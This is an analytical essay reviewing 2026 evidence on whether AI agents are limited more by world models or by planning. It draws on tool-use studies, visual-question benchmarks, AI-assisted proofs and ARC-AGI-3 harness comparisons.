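The stronger planner without a world model had the highest overall score of the 14 combinations in the study, so it more than made up for the missing world model on accuracy. Adding a world model to the weaker planner raised its overall score because the agent chose tools and filled in their settings better, but the agent fulfilled less of what the user had asked for.

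The number of tool calls gives the opposite ranking. Without a world model, the stronger planner made about four times as many calls as the weaker one and took more than three times as long. With any of the world models, it made between 1.1 and 7.9 calls. Ganapavarapu and Patel conclude that a stronger planner doesn't replace a world model where efficiency matters, and propose a score that rewards fewer calls. But an average of 1.9 calls looks too low for tasks that need two or three services, so some of these plans were probably incomplete. Fewer real calls also didn't mean less computation. With the weaker planner, the version in the table processed 90,000 tokens per task, compared with 50,000 for the baseline.

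The baseline's main advantage may be that it could see real search results. When a search returned nothing, it could try another, while the other agents continued with plans based on invented replies. No world model can predict what a live database contains today. Rodney Brooks's remark that the world is its own best model applies well here, since a lookup takes little effort and does no damage. But in a task that involved deleting files or paying invoices, 30 exploratory calls could be a serious problem.

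The study also tests a simpler way of planning with a world model. Judging by the token totals, though, most versions of it ran on only 8 to 11 of the 24 tasks, so their scores can't safely be compared with the rest.

### Which part is the limit

In mathematics and programming, language models seem to be limited by how well they can evaluate candidate solutions or, once a reliable check is available, by whether they can produce a good candidate at all. For agents in an environment, the evidence suggests that the limit is using predictions to choose actions. Qian's agents had perfect predictions and mostly failed to benefit from them, and WorldEvolver's predictions improved greatly while its success rates barely changed. On the strict definition, a better world model therefore does not reliably make today's language agents more competent. More planning does not reliably help either, since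 forced simulation and tree search with a poor judge both made agents worse.

The studies can't separate the effects of planning and knowledge much further, because the two are hard to isolate within a language model. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the agent both a better planner and more knowledge of what the tools do, which is part of a world model. In the same study, adding a world model also added tree search and removed the agent's chance to react to real results. When a larger model beats a smaller one given more samples, the reason may be the larger model's knowledge, better judgement, or internal reasoning.

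A small test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of prediction. They kept the agent fixed and gave it no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect ones. Compared with no predictions, perfect ones brought the agent's actions closer to a teacher's, and noisy ones moved them further away. The test scored single actions, not completed tasks, and didn't vary how far ahead the agent looked. Repeating it at several planning depths with the same judge would help separate the effects of prediction quality and planning depth, which the other studies leave mixed together.

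## Where deployed systems are strong and weak

Controlled tests of that kind mostly involve small models and narrow tasks. The strongest deployed systems have a much broader record of successes and failures, but they differ from one another in many ways at once, so their record is harder to interpret.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade. The usual explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is evolutionary. Natural selection worked on seeing and walking for millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People underestimate how hard the older skills are because they use them without awareness.

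If this is right, much of human competence comes from perception that evolution had already developed, and deliberation is a small addition to it. That fits the claim that world models matter more than planning, at least if "world model" includes encoding. But the order of difficulty need not be the same for engineers as it was for evolution. Neural networks learn from recorded data, and there is far more text and image data than data on touch, such as what a hand feels as it closes around a cup.

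The paradox also rests on selected examples. People discuss tasks that are easy for humans and hard for computers, or the reverse, but rarely mention tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Some of the newest evidence has the same problem.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Google researchers built a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without any expertise, and gave it to 18 models (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

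The questions come in families of four close variants. The same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated tries. We should expect much of this drop from occasional mistakes. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. With several attempts, the five models could solve every family, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but apply them unreliably.

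Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This is unusually direct evidence about representation and deliberation, because a developer can change how long a model reasons without changing the network. If the network's description of a picture doesn't record which mugs are steaming, no amount of reasoning about that description will recover the answer. With a text question, the model receives every word exactly, so it has the information it needs to correct a hasty answer.

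Training may also explain the results. Developers train models to reason using problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and programming, so models may have learned to deliberate well about text and badly about pictures, even when their description of the picture is good enough. The test also gave them no tools, so they couldn't enlarge part of an image. The results suggest that reasoning can't make up for poor encoding. But hardly any of the questions require comparing sequences of actions, so the results don't show how much planning depth matters in tasks that need it.

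### What the filter does

Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that the failure look absurd for such a capable system. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

The filter removes most questions that models almost always answer correctly, but it keeps many that they usually answer correctly. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts, and one failure is enough to keep a question. If every model has a 95% chance of answering correctly, the filter will keep the question 64% of the time. If the chance is 99.9%, the filter will keep it only 2% of the time.

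The filtering could affect the 73% figure. If the five filtering models were weakest at vision, more visual questions would survive, and other models with the same weakness would make most of their mistakes on them. The figure also depends on what share of the questions were visual before filtering.

The filter's effect on the finding about extra reasoning is harder to judge. If the filtering models reasoned at length, they would have removed many of the text questions that reasoning solves, making the advantage that extra reasoning still shows on text more impressive. If they answered quickly, the filter would have kept text questions that need only a little more thought, exaggerating that advantage.

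A second benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), avoids this problem. It has 2,876 short-answer visual questions, in categories ranging from reading printed text to following moving objects. Model performance played no part in establishing that people could solve the questions, and the benchmark excludes questions that a model could answer from general knowledge without the visual input. Models still showed consistent weaknesses, so these weaknesses are not just a product of choosing questions that models had failed.

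*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the causes of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks that call for intuitive judgements about a scene.

| Cause of failure | Share of failures | Component it is closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging something visible, such as size or facing direction | 53% | Encoding |
| Failing to infer something not directly visible, such as a hidden quantity | 41% | Encoding or prediction |
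| Drawing a bad conclusion from correct facts | 5% | Deliberation |

With one attempt per task, the models failed about 68% of the time, far more often than on Google's test. When the task was to judge whether an object could be used in a certain way, misjudging size and fit caused 62% of the failures. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause, so a vote among several models would often repeat the mistake.

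The table supports the claim under the strict definition of a world model. But reasoning errors make up a small share of the total partly because the tasks test intuitive visual judgement and rarely require long chains of logic.

### Proofs and the search behind them

The most impressive recent successes are in mathematics, where systems can deliberate for a long time and their work can be reliably checked. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

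A month earlier, an internal Anthropic model had refuted a standard assumption in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The best methods took about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, giving a method with an exponent of 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. But the hypothesis ruled out even this improvement, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard.

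Together with the mug example, these results look like Moravec's paradox, with a system that can prove difficult theorems but can't reliably count cups. They also seem to show that deliberation matters more than representation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one benchmark's organisers think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

"Exhaustively" can't be meant literally. If each line of a proof had only ten plausible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of 100 lines, and this one had 17 million lines. A search can find a proof among so many possibilities only if something proposes good lines and recognises promising directions. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof. The model, which had learned from a large body of human mathematics, had to provide that guidance. In the terms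 used for game programs, Lean's check is perfect, but the policy and most of the value function are learned.

People also contributed to both results. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). To separate the effects of search and knowledge, researchers would have to give the same model much less time and give a model with less mathematical training much more time. We can't infer how either would have done from one success with one combination of training and time.

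The proofs also do not test a dynamics model, since the result of adding a line is already known. If learned knowledge was decisive here, that supports the claim only under the broad definition of a world model.

### Tasks with and without a check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A proof can be checked for validity, but there is no comparable test for whether a business strategy is good.

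We would expect a performance gap between tasks with and without a reliable check whether search or learning matters more, so the gap isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Imperfect checkers limit what search can gain from extra attempts. Reinforcement learning also depends on a reliable check, and a model trained with one starts the next problem with a better policy and better judgement.

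Some of the gap may also come from measurement. Progress on verifiable tasks shows up in scores, but if models became 10% better at giving strategic advice, it might take years for anyone to show it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games launched in March 2026, tests more of what an agent needs in an unfamiliar environment. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal, so they have to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan. People can solve all the games.

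Models did extremely badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The foundation's staff reviewed 160 replays and found three common failures. In one, which they named "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly identifies an action's immediate effect but wrongly infers how the game works.

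By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of symbols recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. The report compares two harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and stores information between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations instead of dropping them.

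| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This is a fairer test than most evidence from deployed systems, because the model is the same throughout. With the standard harness, raising reasoning from none to the maximum adds 27.5 points. With the adapter it adds only 1.9, although scores that close to 100% leave little room for improvement. The model does far better with good memory and no reasoning than with poor memory and maximum reasoning.

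Memory is part of encoding, but crediting the whole gain to the world model would be too simple, because the adapter can preserve the model's unfinished plans as well as the rules it has worked out. "No reasoning" also refers to a setting for each response, and a network can look ahead internally without writing anything down.

With the standard harness, more reasoning also cut the total cost of the runs, from about $50,000 without reasoning to $26,000 at maximum effort, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves.

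ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few actions. To set a baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize observed that once frontier models understand how a game works, they usually carry out a solution about as efficiently as people do, which suggests that learning the rules is the harder part. But action counts don't include thinking, and people search very little when they meet a new game, so the model may have saved actions by thinking through possibilities that people tried.

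In another test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code and was free to choose its own design. It built both a world model and a planner. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

### How unfamiliar the games are

An agent could also do well at these games from prior knowledge of the genre. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Anthropic's Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them by exploring. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

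Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. Both points seem fair. Still, the first puzzle shows that a good model of the rules, learned in training, can replace exploration entirely. The second suggests that such a model may help little, or even mislead, when the rules change.

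The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomes the evidence that GPT-6 Astra builds them, but he calls their robustness the key question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have definite goals. Because the games report when a level is complete, success is verifiable, as it is in mathematics.

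### Robots

None of these tests covers movement, the other half of Moravec's paradox. LeCun's learned models are meant for physical tasks, and the results there were more modest. Even with two levels of planning, a robot arm often failed to move a cup or a box to the right place, which a small child can do easily. That arm used a research model, and the best commercial robots may do much better.

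A household robot would need both a world model and planning, and it would need more reliable perception than a chatbot does. Suppose that clearing a table takes 20 visual judgements, such as whether a glass is empty or how close it is to the edge. A robot that gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 98% of the time. The robot can correct some errors by looking again, but it can't undo knocking a glass off the table. Deeper planning would help only if the robot perceived the table correctly or planned for the possibility that it hadn't.

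### Rankings that depend on the setup

The scores people often use to compare deployed systems depend on both the model and the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6, with no change to the model itself, scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 once the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. The newest figures, from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal, show the same effect.

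| Model | Best published score on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads in one column and Claude Fable 5.2 in the other. Claude Fable 5.2's lead may come from writing more useful notes, so the second column alone doesn't establish that it understands unfamiliar environments better.

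Other comparisons suggest explanations but can't confirm them. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves 96.5% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the player infers a rule from worked examples. It scores 2.55% on the interactive games, where the player has to gather the evidence. The difference could come from poor exploration, weak memory, a bad model of the rules, shallow planning or the harness. The larger models that do well on both also differ from it in training data and practice with similar tasks. Size or either of these other differences could have improved both their world models and their planning.
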